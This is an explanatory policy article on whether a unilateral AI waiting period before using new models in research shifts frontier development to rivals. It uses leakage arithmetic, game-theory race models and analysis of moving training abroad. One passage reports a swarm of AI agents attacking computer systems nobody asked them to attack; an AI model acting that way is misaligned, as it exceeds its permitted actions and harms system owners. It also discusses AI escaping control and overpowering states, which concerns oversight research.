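# Does a unilateral AI waiting period just move frontier development elsewhere?

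## What is the leakage and race objection to a waiting period?

In AI policy, a waiting period is a required minimum interval before a developer may train a successor to its most capable model, release that successor, or use it in AI research. It is meant to give safety work time to catch up with what the models can do. The main strategic objection is that when a company or country waits alone, development moves to places where no restriction applies, or rivals keep working and close the gap. If those rivals are less careful, the world may end up in more danger than before.

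Critics usually present this as one argument. It bundles together several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

### Models, training runs and compute

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability yet reached. Developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI produce one through a training run. In the long first stage, called pretraining, thousands of specialised chips process a vast body of text and other data for weeks or months, repeatedly adjusting the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to improve its predictions. Shorter stages then train the model to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

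Compute is the processing power used to train an AI model and later to run it. It matters to the objection because it is scarce. If one developer leaves chips idle, another can rent them, and engineers and investors' money can move to other developers too.

Developers also use their existing models to help build the next ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave this as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because it had become better at building its successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. His other reason was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He called for "pacing", which he distinguished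 from halting. Under pacing, training continues, but companies take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so.

### Where a wait can fall

A wait before training postpones the run itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic did this in November 2026, when it put off its next model by six weeks, a delay Amodei called "very substantial". The company's other research continued in the meantime.

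A waiting period before release lets the developer finish the model but temporarily keeps it from the public. Donald Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 includes a mild, voluntary version, which gives the government 30 days to review a frontier model. According to SC World's *Trump executive order on AI calls for voluntary 30-day review period*, the government first wanted 90 days and the industry reportedly wanted 14.

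The newest proposal, and the one now under debate, is a wait before a model can be used in research. On 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) outlined five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Under the central passage, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, a developer could not use a model with significantly greater capabilities to improve the capabilities of future frontier models for a period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. A qualified agency could lengthen the period substantially. Amodei reasons that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree, ranging from AI that writes data-filtering code and makes chip operations more efficient, which companies have used for years, to a model that builds its successor with no human intervention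 or understanding. He intends the waiting period to draw a line somewhere between the two.

Under a waiting period, a developer that had finished training model B would keep using the older model A to write code and run experiments while other staff tested B for faults. B would join the work on model C only when the period ended. Amodei compares the rule to "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gould and Bostock, 2026, *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*). Control rods absorb neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction in check. The slowdown would be fairly small because, as Gould and Bostock point out, model A is only slightly behind model B. Published estimates put the delay to the most advanced AI at a few months. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself as an experiment.

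R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) cites a tracker that put the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases at 49 days in the first part of 2026. At that pace, a developer would often release a newer model before a 60-day wait on the last one ended. How often the rule would delay a release therefore depends a good deal on what counts as "significantly greater".

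How much rivals benefit also depends on when the wait occurs. During a delay before release, competitors can take customers and revenue from the developer. A delay before training may free chips for rivals to use, unless the developer has other work for them. Under Amodei's rule, as worded, the developer could keep serving customers and its chips would stay in use, but its research would slow. That seems to leave rivals the least to take, although they could still gain on the developer.

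### The objection and the people who make it

In its strongest form, the objection is that many organisations can build powerful AI, and the commercial and military rewards for doing so are enormous. A rule that binds one developer leaves those rewards in place, so others have every reason to build what it gives up. The bound developer also loses its position at the front, where it could have set an example, and some of its lead. If it uses two months of that lead on a moderately dangerous model, it won't have them later, when models are more dangerous. And if its rivals are careless or hostile, the wait has used up the only margin of safety.

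Amodei made much the same point about having a lead in an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a publication on China and technology. He suggested that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it might spend six months of that lead making its own systems safe. If the two countries were even, the United States would have to fear both that China's systems were unsafe and that China would use them to dominate, and he saw no good options in that case.

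Members of the American government put the objection more bluntly in September 2026, though they were talking about moratoriums and regulation in general because the 60 to 90 day proposal did not yet exist. In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already called China getting ahead the "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In early September he added that nothing else would matter if China pulled away (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). On 13 September, the day after Amodei's first essay, Trump told reporters that he wanted to keep the American lead because "whoever wins AI, wins" (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026).

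Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, came closest to stating a mechanism. He told CNN the same day that "we cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us," Murphy (2026) reported in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*. On 29 September, after AI executives had signed voluntary safety commitments at the White House, he spoke of balancing safety against "the necessity of maintaining our edge over China," in remarks his office published as *Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump* (2026).

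In the CNN interview, Johnson also said that if the companies at the frontier wanted to slow down, "that's fine". David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, likewise told Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to "go ahead" and to stop pretending that they needed anyone's permission. This makes Johnson's position somewhat odd, because a Chinese developer gains as much from a slowdown that an American company chooses as from an equal one that Congress imposes. A company that slows down by itself also leaves its American rivals free to continue, whereas a law could bind them all. Johnson and Sacks may expect voluntary slowdowns to be shorter or easier to reverse. That would be a reasonable argument about the design of rules, but it is separate from the argument about China.

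Those who want to slow down also accept much of the objection, but they disagree about whether to pause. Amodei told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries did not slow as well, according to a Reuters report cited by Qi (2026) in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. His November essay calls a full stop or pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build AI first. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei's answer to the worry about China is that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Lifland, who wants a much longer slowdown than Amodei, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer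 than the American lead. He concludes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a deal with China.

The dispute goes back at least to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, replied that such a pause would simply benefit China. Amodei had a different objection. In his September 2026 essay, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling strong ones, so nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. He believes that this has changed, and that an extra year or two would now be very valuable. The worry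 about rivals remains, and having a use for the extra time does not resolve it.

### The claims inside it

The objection is easier to test in pieces:

1. Relocation. The restricted developer moves its own work to another jurisdiction, for instance by training its next model in a foreign data centre. This makes sense only as a way around a law. A company that waits by its own choice has nothing to escape from.
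2. Substitution at home. Unrestricted rivals in the same country take over customers, staff, capital or chips. The claim has most force when one company waits alone. A national law that covers every frontier developer largely closes this route, and Amodei has asked Congress to put the same kind of brake on all of Anthropic's competitors, as Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle de nouveau à ralentir le développement de l'IA*, notes.
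3. Substitution abroad. Foreign developers, above all Chinese ones, take over the same things. A national law leaves this route open. But the foreign developer has to be able to turn what it gains into faster progress, and extra revenue is of limited use to a company that cannot buy more chips.
4. Race response. Rivals decide to speed up, or to cut safety work, because the leader has slowed. This is a claim about their decisions, and it could hold even if not one customer or engineer changed sides. The effect could also run the other way. Amodei concedes in his November essay that being ahead "also accelerates the field". If a leader's speed pulls the others along, a slower leader takes some of the pressure off.
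5. Less careful rivals. The developers who gain take fewer precautions than the one that waits. The other four claims concern how much work moves or speeds up, and this one determines how bad that would be. If the rivals were just as careful, leakage would cancel some of the benefit of waiting, but it would not by itself make the world more dangerous.

The fifth claim is often made alongside a separate worry about who holds the technology. Amodei wrote in September that it would be a "grave danger" to America and everyone else if China were ahead in AI. *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) quotes this passage and reports that Beijing dismissed his warning as fearmongering. A Chinese laboratory could be careful about accidents and still worry him because of what its government might do with the AI it builds. Evidence about safety practices helps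 show whether a laboratory is careless, but it has little bearing on that fear.

### Losing a lead is not leakage

Leakage is extra frontier development elsewhere caused by the restriction. A leader's lead can shrink without any leakage. Suppose a rival is eight months behind the leader, the leader stops for two months, and the rival does exactly what it would have done anyway. The lead shrinks to six months, but leakage is zero because the rival has made no extra progress. The date on which anybody first reaches a given capability moves back by two months.

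If the leader has an eight-month lead and stops for ten months, the rival reaches the capability two months before the leader does. The capability then arrives eight months late instead of ten, and there is still no leakage. In general, when the rival keeps its old pace, the first arrival is delayed by the wait or the lead, whichever is shorter.

Johnson's warning that China "will overlap us" is therefore a claim about the lead, and it could come true without any leakage. Leakage can also be high while America's lead over China barely changes, for example if one American company waits and its customers and engineers go to another. China probably won't stop, but it follows only that the lead would narrow. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long the wait is compared with the lead, and on how much it matters who arrives first.

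### The leakage rate

The leakage rate is the extra progress elsewhere divided by the progress forgone where the restriction applies. "Elsewhere" includes domestic rivals if a single company waits, but only foreign developers if a whole country does.

Suppose a waiting period causes restricted developers to forgo 100 units of progress and unrestricted developers to make 30 units more than they otherwise would have. The leakage rate is then 30%, and the world is 70 units behind where it would have been. Nobody measures AI progress in such units, but the arithmetic helps clarify what a critic would have to show.

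To include the claim about carelessness, suppose each unit of progress elsewhere is *k* times as dangerous as a unit at home. If a home unit carries 1 unit of danger, the wait removes 100 units of danger and leakage adds back 30 × *k*. When *k* is 2, leakage adds back 60, so danger still falls by 40. The wait stops reducing danger when the leakage rate reaches 1/*k*, which is 50% when *k* is 2.

| Danger per unit elsewhere (*k*) | Leakage rate at which the benefit is gone | Change in danger at 30% leakage |
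|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | −70 |
| 2 | 50% | −40 |
| 3 | 33% | −10 |
| 5 | 20% | +50 |

A critic who thinks the rivals are twice as dangerous thus has to show that more than half of the forgone progress would reappear elsewhere as extra progress, while one who thinks they are five times as dangerous has to show only that more than a fifth would. Two people who agree about how much work would move can still disagree about the policy because they assume different values of *k*. If work relocates with the same staff and methods, *k* might be close to 1, or higher if the new location has weaker oversight.

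The calculation so far leaves out the safety work developers could do during the waiting period, which is Amodei's whole reason for pacing. If they still make 400 units of progress at home in that time, and the safety work makes each unit 5% less dangerous, that removes another 20 units of danger. With *k* at 2, the break-even leakage rate rises from 50% to 60%.

A race response can raise the total danger even with no leakage. Suppose the rivals were going to make 200 units anyway, but they now see a chance to win and cut corners, which raises the danger of each unit from 2 to 2.1. That adds 20 to the total even if they don't speed up, and wipes out the gain from the extra safety work. A small loss of care across everything a rival does can matter as much as a sizeable amount of leaked work.

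## When does waiting alone make sense in a race?

A leader deciding whether to wait has to guess how its rivals will respond, while the rivals are guessing what the leader will do. Game theory studies decisions like this mathematically. Its models of AI races leave out most of what real companies and governments worry about, but they show which belief each conclusion depends on.

### Two games that differ in one number

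Suppose a leader and a rival each choose to wait or to race. The first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the rival's. With these payoffs they are in a prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| **Leader races** | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by racing, whether the other waits (12 instead of 10) or races (1 instead of 0). So both race and get 1, although both would have preferred the 10 they would each have got if both had waited.

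An assurance game, also known as a stag hunt, looks almost the same:

| | Rival waits | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Leader waits** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **Leader races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) uses these payoffs for competition between the United States and China over superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. It calls the game a trust dilemma. Only the payoff for racing while the other side waits has changed, from 12 to 2, but now each side does best by waiting if the other waits. Both sides waiting is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Both sides racing is also an equilibrium, because neither wants to be the only one that waits.

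The objection to a waiting period is that a rival who sees the leader wait will press on and take the advantage. This assumes that the rival, at least, is in a prisoner's dilemma. Pressing on makes sense if the payoff is 12 but is a mistake if it is 2. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) identifies four assumptions behind the case for racing, one of which is that some other actor is already racing or probably will. In an assurance game, that might be true only because the other actor assumes the same about the United States.

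The objection still holds in a weaker form, because a leader who is certain that the rival will race should race too, since racing is then worth 1 and waiting is worth 0. But a little doubt is enough to change this. If the leader thinks the rival will wait with probability *p*, waiting is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), so waiting is better once *p* exceeds one ninth, or about 11%. If mutual waiting were worth only 3, *p* would have to exceed one half. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that checks on an agreement could work even if they were far from perfect, provided that both sides regard a race as extremely dangerous.

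The drop from 12 to 2 comes from the belief that a hurried win would probably be a disaster for the winner too. A developer sees a large prize in racing while others wait if it expects to control whatever it builds, but not if it expects to lose control of it.

Some heads of AI companies talk as if they were in an assurance game. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts an exchange at Davos in January 2026. Asked if he would call for a pause that all competitors were certain to join, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. This is only weak evidence about their payoffs, since someone in a prisoner's dilemma would also like everybody else to pause and has good reason to sound agreeable.

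Fear alone can start a race in an assurance game. International relations scholars call a similar problem the security dilemma. When one state acts to protect itself, others become less secure and respond in kind, and each takes the other's precautions as a threat. If American developers speed up because they fear China, Chinese developers have more reason to speed up, which seems to confirm the original fear.

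### Why racing may defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman grant the advocates of racing their main assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They argue that under those assumptions a race is extremely dangerous. A nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. If the state that built the system lost control of it, the system could destroy that state, since it could defeat a superpower's armed forces. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge might be too powerful for a democracy to restrain.

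The argument depends mostly on AI giving a decisive advantage. If AI raised military power gradually, rivals could keep up, and states would have much less reason to attack or to race. The argument favours an agreement over a race, but in a trust dilemma a state still does better to race against a rival that will not stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite result. In its model, players race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the prospect of coming second destroys the value of waiting. The size of the catastrophe makes no difference if the disaster is just as likely whether or not the leader waits, since the expected harm is then the same either way. So the case for waiting alone depends a good deal on whether a leader's restraint makes disaster less likely or just changes who causes it.

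### One decision worked through

Suppose the leader can either rush or wait. A safe win by the leader is worth 1, a disaster is worth 0, and a safe win by the rival is worth *v*. If the leader rushes, it wins the race, but the result is a disaster with probability *r*, so the expected value of rushing is 1 − *r*.

If the leader waits, the rival wins with probability *q*. The chance of disaster is then *w* if the leader wins and *d* if the rival does. Waiting is better if

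(1 − *q*)(1 − *w*) + *q*(1 − *d*)*v* > 1 − *r*

If *r* = 0.3, *w* = 0.1, *d* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.5, rushing is worth 0.7 and waiting is worth 0.9(1 − *q*) + 0.35*q*, or 0.9 − 0.55*q*. Waiting is therefore better for the leader as long as *q*, the chance that the rival wins, is below about 0.36. If the risk from rushing, *r*, is only 0.12, that limit falls to about 0.04.

Rearranging the inequality makes it easier to see why:

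*q* < (*r* − *w*) / [(1 − *w*) − (1 − *d*)*v*]

The numerator is the risk that waiting removes, and the denominator is what the leader loses if the rival wins. The next table changes one number at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Waiting is better while *q* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.36 |
| Rushing is less dangerous (*r* = 0.12) | 0.04 |
| Waiting removes half as much risk (*w* = 0.2) | 0.22 |
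| The rival is twice as dangerous (*d* = 0.6) | 0.29 |
| A safe win by the rival is as bad as a disaster (*v* = 0) | 0.22 |
| A safe win is equally good whoever gets it (*v* = 1) | 1.00 |

These numbers are illustrative, and people dispute every quantity. The danger of rushing, *r*, probably matters most. Two people who agree on everything else can reach opposite conclusions if one puts *r* at 12% and the other at 30%. Amodei's reason for rejecting a pause in 2023, that nobody could have said what to do with the time, implies that *w* was about equal to *r*. If they are equal, the numerator is zero and no lead is long enough to justify waiting. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China pulled away suggests a *v* close to 0. The value of *q* depends mostly on how long the wait is compared with the lead. Several groups have tried to measure that lead for the United States and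 China.

In this example, doubling the rival's carelessness lowers the limit only from 0.36 to 0.29. The leader already counts a safe win by the rival as half a loss, so it loses less when that win becomes less safe.

Katzke and Futerman give an example in which a state builds superintelligence despite the danger. The United States thinks that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that holding back carries a 20% risk that China will build it, which it considers as bad as losing control. In the notation above, *r* is 0.1 and *w* and *v* are both 0, so waiting is better only if *q* is below 0.1. Since *q* is 0.2, the United States goes ahead.

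A wait of 60 to 90 days would change both the risk and the rival's chances much less than in these examples. If it cut the risk from 30% to 29%, with *d* and *v* as in the starting case, waiting would be worthwhile if *q* were below about 0.028.

The inequality somewhat understates the case for waiting, because it assumes that a leader who rushes always wins. Only the extra chance of losing that the wait creates should count against waiting. If the rival would win 10% of the time even if the leader rushed, the limit in the starting case rises from 0.36 to about 0.43.

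It also leaves out how much worse a disaster might be than losing. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) makes that the central quantity in a model of two states. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 0 if the winner takes everything, and a disaster is worth −*C*. Racing carries a 15% risk of disaster. When the two states are evenly matched and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that each state should pause if the other does once *C* exceeds about 1.6, but should pause while the other races only if *C* exceeds about 8.9.

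A lead sharply lowers the second figure. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides race, it should pause alone once *C* exceeds about 1.4, even though pausing cuts its chance of winning to 62%. Less uncertainty or a bigger prize makes racing more attractive. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work with the Future of Life Institute, set out to defend a moratorium, but their model is a better guide to a waiting period, because "pausing" in it means developing with maximum safety, and a state that pauses can still win.

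### How much care a leader can afford

Developers also choose how careful to be, and being careful usually slows them down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and later researchers have built on the model. Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

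A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team succeeds, where *e* is enmity. The payoff 1 − *e* equals *v* above. The larger *μ* is, the more the race depends on skill rather than on cutting corners.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *se*. But the cut also adds *ε* to the risk of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases in which the team would have won anyway. In equilibrium the gain and the loss balance, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*. This gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*), capped at 1 (total safety), and the chance of disaster is 1 − *s*.

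Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With *μ* = 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 70% | 0% | 40% |
| Their own | 50% | 75% | 33% | 58% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 75% | 30% | 54% |

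More enmity between teams always makes things worse. Adding teams nearly always does too, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

A less intuitive finding is that the race is safest when teams don't know where they stand, because a team that knows its position also knows when cutting corners could make the difference. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) qualifies this. A team that learns it is hopelessly behind may give up, which lowers the risk, and a team that overestimates its rival may cut more corners than it needs to.

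The case in which every team's capability is public bears most directly on waiting alone. Suppose the leader chooses safety level *s* and is ahead of the second team by *Δ*. To overtake the leader, the second team would have to cut its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which is then roughly what winning is worth to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the second team's enmity toward the leader. The two are equal when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake it. With a lead of 0.4, that level is 0.4 against a rival with enmity 1 and 0.8 against one with enmity 0.5. Amodei's idea of using part of a lead for safety follows much the same logic, and in this model the amount a leader can use depends on how badly the rival wants to stop it from winning.

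These results depend on assuming that the first AI determines the whole outcome, that only the winner's precautions matter, and that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit. The teams also choose only once, so no team can see another hold back and then do the same. The model therefore excludes the main way waiting alone might change a rival's behaviour.

### When a laggard gambles

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard (the side that is behind) may take its biggest risks before it catches up. Leaders often worry about the reverse, that a rival will become reckless once it has nearly caught up, and this can happen too.

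In one model, two states gain knowledge of a technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A disaster hurts both states. The state that is behind, the laggard, waits until it catches up if relations are only moderately hostile or its technology is too crude to win with. If hostility is high and its crude version has a decent chance of winning, the laggard deploys it despite the risk of disaster. Catching up makes the laggard more careful because it could then get the same performance from a version it understood better.

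A leader that waits and lets the gap close therefore raises the risk if its rival is weak or moderately hostile, but may lower it if the rival is capable and very hostile. Stafford and colleagues warn against reading this as advice to manage the gap. They suggest that reducing hostility, which never raises the risk in their model, may work better.

The paper also finds that safety research can backfire. In one example with low enmity, the laggard stops deploying once the risk from its most powerful version passes about 17%. If research brings the risk back below that level, the laggard is tempted to deploy again, and the overall danger rises. A leader could conceivably have this effect on a rival by using a waiting period to make a risky technology slightly safer and then sharing the results.

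These results assume that disaster is worse than losing, and that a state that waits long enough will learn enough to make the technology perfectly safe. Both assumptions favour patience. Stafford and colleagues drop the second in an extension and get largely similar results. In their model, states also learn at a fixed rate, so a laggard can gamble but can't work faster when it sees the leader waiting.

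There is a little experimental evidence that desperation leads competitors who are behind to take more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. They also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, which gives some reason to think that restraint can spread. But people playing an idealised game are very different from a government or an AI company.

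### Bargaining, and what a rival does next

Even if a leader can safely wait, doing so alone may weaken its bargaining position. A state that wants a joint slowdown can offer its own restraint in exchange for the other side's, and can threaten to race if the other side refuses. If it waits first, it gives up that restraint without getting anything in return. If the rival also concludes that the state will keep waiting whatever happens, the threat is no longer credible and the rival has no reason to sign an agreement.

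The argument against waiting alone is strongest when the halt is long and unconditional. A leader that waits 60 days and can then restart keeps most of its bargaining power, much as a nuclear power that scraps a few warheads as a gesture keeps its deterrent.

A rival might slow down when the leader does, because it may have been hurrying out of fear of the leader or keeping up by copying the leader's work. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh work out when this response is enough to justify stopping first. In their model, two firms advance a technology, each can stop for good, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, then past a certain level of risk, a firm can stop knowing that its rival will stop too.

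Slow news and distrust weaken the case for stopping first. In one example with a very high risk of disaster, racing forever is worth about 1.2 times a firm's current annual profit (if the model's unit of time is a year), stopping while the rival never does is worth 0.7 times, and a joint stop is worth 10 times. If the rival would learn of the stop at once, stopping first is worthwhile when there is at least about a 5% chance that the rival is a firm that would follow. If the news takes a year on average, the chance has to be at least about 11%. These thresholds are low because racing in this example usually ends in disaster within a year or so. When the risk is small compared with the profits, each firm prefers to keep racing whatever the other does. Faster news can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

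A waiting period, however, is temporary. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can slow down and speed up again while safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, measured against a top development speed of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate *β*. If the hazard from racing (the rate at which disasters strike) is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, a leader benefits from holding back briefly, even against a rival that always races. Between these thresholds, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the leader's best choice depends on what it expects the rival to do.

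In one case from this middle range, a leader with a small advantage slows down until its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, the leader gets 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, about 1.5% less than the 0.3448 it would have got by racing from the start. If the rival starts pacing after catching up, the leader does better by having slowed down.

Fudenberg and Koh show that firms can sustain pacing in this range with a simple rule under which each paces as long as the other does and races if the other stops. That largely answers the bargaining objection, since the threat to race remains. The rule also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowing a rival's capabilities made a race more dangerous, but here restraint depends on knowing the rival's conduct. When firms keep new models hidden until release, a firm can build a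 lead before its rival notices. At intermediate levels of risk, pacing then breaks down if the delay before release is too long.

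## Can a developer move frontier training abroad to avoid a waiting period?

An American developer facing a compulsory wait could try to do the restricted work in another country, by moving its own hardware there or renting someone else's. Moving hardware takes far longer than the 60 to 90 day wait Amodei has proposed. Renting is quicker, and Chinese developers already train models on chips they rent abroad. But a law can bind a company wherever its computers are, so whether working abroad avoids the wait depends more on how Congress writes the rule than on the technology.

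### Moving the hardware

The chips in a frontier training run constantly exchange partial results, so they have to be in one place, or in a few places joined by very fast links. The developer also needs enough power there to run the chips, engineers to manage the run, and money to pay for it. The building times in this table come from *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026). The other entries are rough.

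| Needed for the run | Time to move it abroad | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Weeks | American export licences, and finding a site that can power them |
| Power, buildings and internal network | About 2 to 3.5 years for a new site | Grid connections, permits and construction |
| Model parameters, code and data | Hours or days | The risk of theft |
| Staff | None if they work remotely, otherwise months | Visas, and people who don't want to move |
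| Capital | Days | Money already spent on American sites can't follow |

The model itself is the easiest part to move. A model with 3 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 6 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can send abroad in 80 minutes. The United States has also dropped its export control on model parameters. The Biden administration introduced the control in January 2025, the Trump administration declined to enforce it, and the Commerce Department formally removed it in November 2026, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

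Buildings are the slowest part. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 22 months to go from project approval to running chips in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in the United Kingdom, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude early planning and getting permission to use the land. Some projects go much faster. OpenAI got the first phase of its Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, running in 13 months, and *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that builders in China can put up 100 megawatts of capacity in 12 months.

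Even a 12-month build takes about four times as long as a 90-day wait, so nobody would build a data centre to avoid a single wait. A permanent rule that imposed a wait after every major model might affect where a developer puts its next site. The effect would depend on whether the wait left the developer's chips idle. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with recent Nvidia chips brings in nearly $200 million a month, so 90 idle days would cost almost $600 million in revenue. Under Amodei's proposal the chips would stay in use, so the incentive to build elsewhere would be much weaker.

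A developer that wants to leave the United States would also find little AI compute elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025, and the European Union had less than 5%. In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put American compute at roughly seven times China's, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Everlyn and colleagues find a smaller gap in the power capacity of data centres of every kind: 56 gigawatts in the United States at the end of 2026, over 24 in China, about 15 in the rest of Asia and the Pacific, and about 14 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa together. That gap is probably smaller because many Chinese data centres hold ordinary servers or weaker AI chips. The figures for AI compute matter more to a developer, and they imply that only about a quarter of the world's supply is abroad.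 Other customers are already using most of that supply.

### The Gulf

The Gulf states look like the most plausible place for new frontier sites outside the United States and China because they have energy and money. The UAE ranks first among the ten countries in the Carnegie study, mainly because it builds quickly, and OpenAI is planning a Stargate site there.

That ranking leaves out the recent war between the United States and Iran. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after the fighting began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. Iran's military has publicly threatened AI infrastructure, including Stargate UAE. If the conflict delayed construction by a year and kept insurance expensive, the UAE would fall from first place to sixth. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers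 overseas* warns more generally that adversaries may increasingly see data centres as a way to harm a rival.

A developer would also need the US government's permission to fill a Gulf data centre with American chips, because the Commerce Department requires licences to export them to the UAE and Saudi Arabia. In November 2025 the department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, or the equivalent, to each of G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. By December, OpenAI's Abilene site alone was running an estimated 100,000 slightly older GB200 chips. If the US government had just imposed a waiting period, it could refuse further licences to anyone who seemed to be avoiding it.

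Export controls may be a weaker barrier in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added licence requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thought chips sent there might end up in China. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement excludes qualifying companies headquartered in the United States, as long as the exporter files reports. That exclusion makes sense for a rule aimed at China, but it means an American developer trying to escape an American waiting period might still ship chips to Malaysia without a licence. Congress would have to close that gap separately.

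### Renting chips at a distance

Chinese developers provide the best evidence that a company can train models in a country where it isn't based. American export controls keep most of Nvidia's best chips out of China, but until November 2026 they did not generally stop a Chinese company from using those chips over a network. In August, *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*, an article in the Chinese business magazine Caijing about the rising risk of using Southeast Asian compute, described a common compromise in which developers train their models in overseas data centres and run the finished models, which takes less computing power, at home.

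On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 model on a cluster of Nvidia GB300 chips in Thailand. Caijing reported that K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, came close to the best closed American models and beat them on some measures. If Kratsios is right, distance did not greatly hinder Moonshot in training a near-frontier model. He also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, meaning training on the outputs of Anthropic's best model, so rented chips may explain only part of K3's quality.

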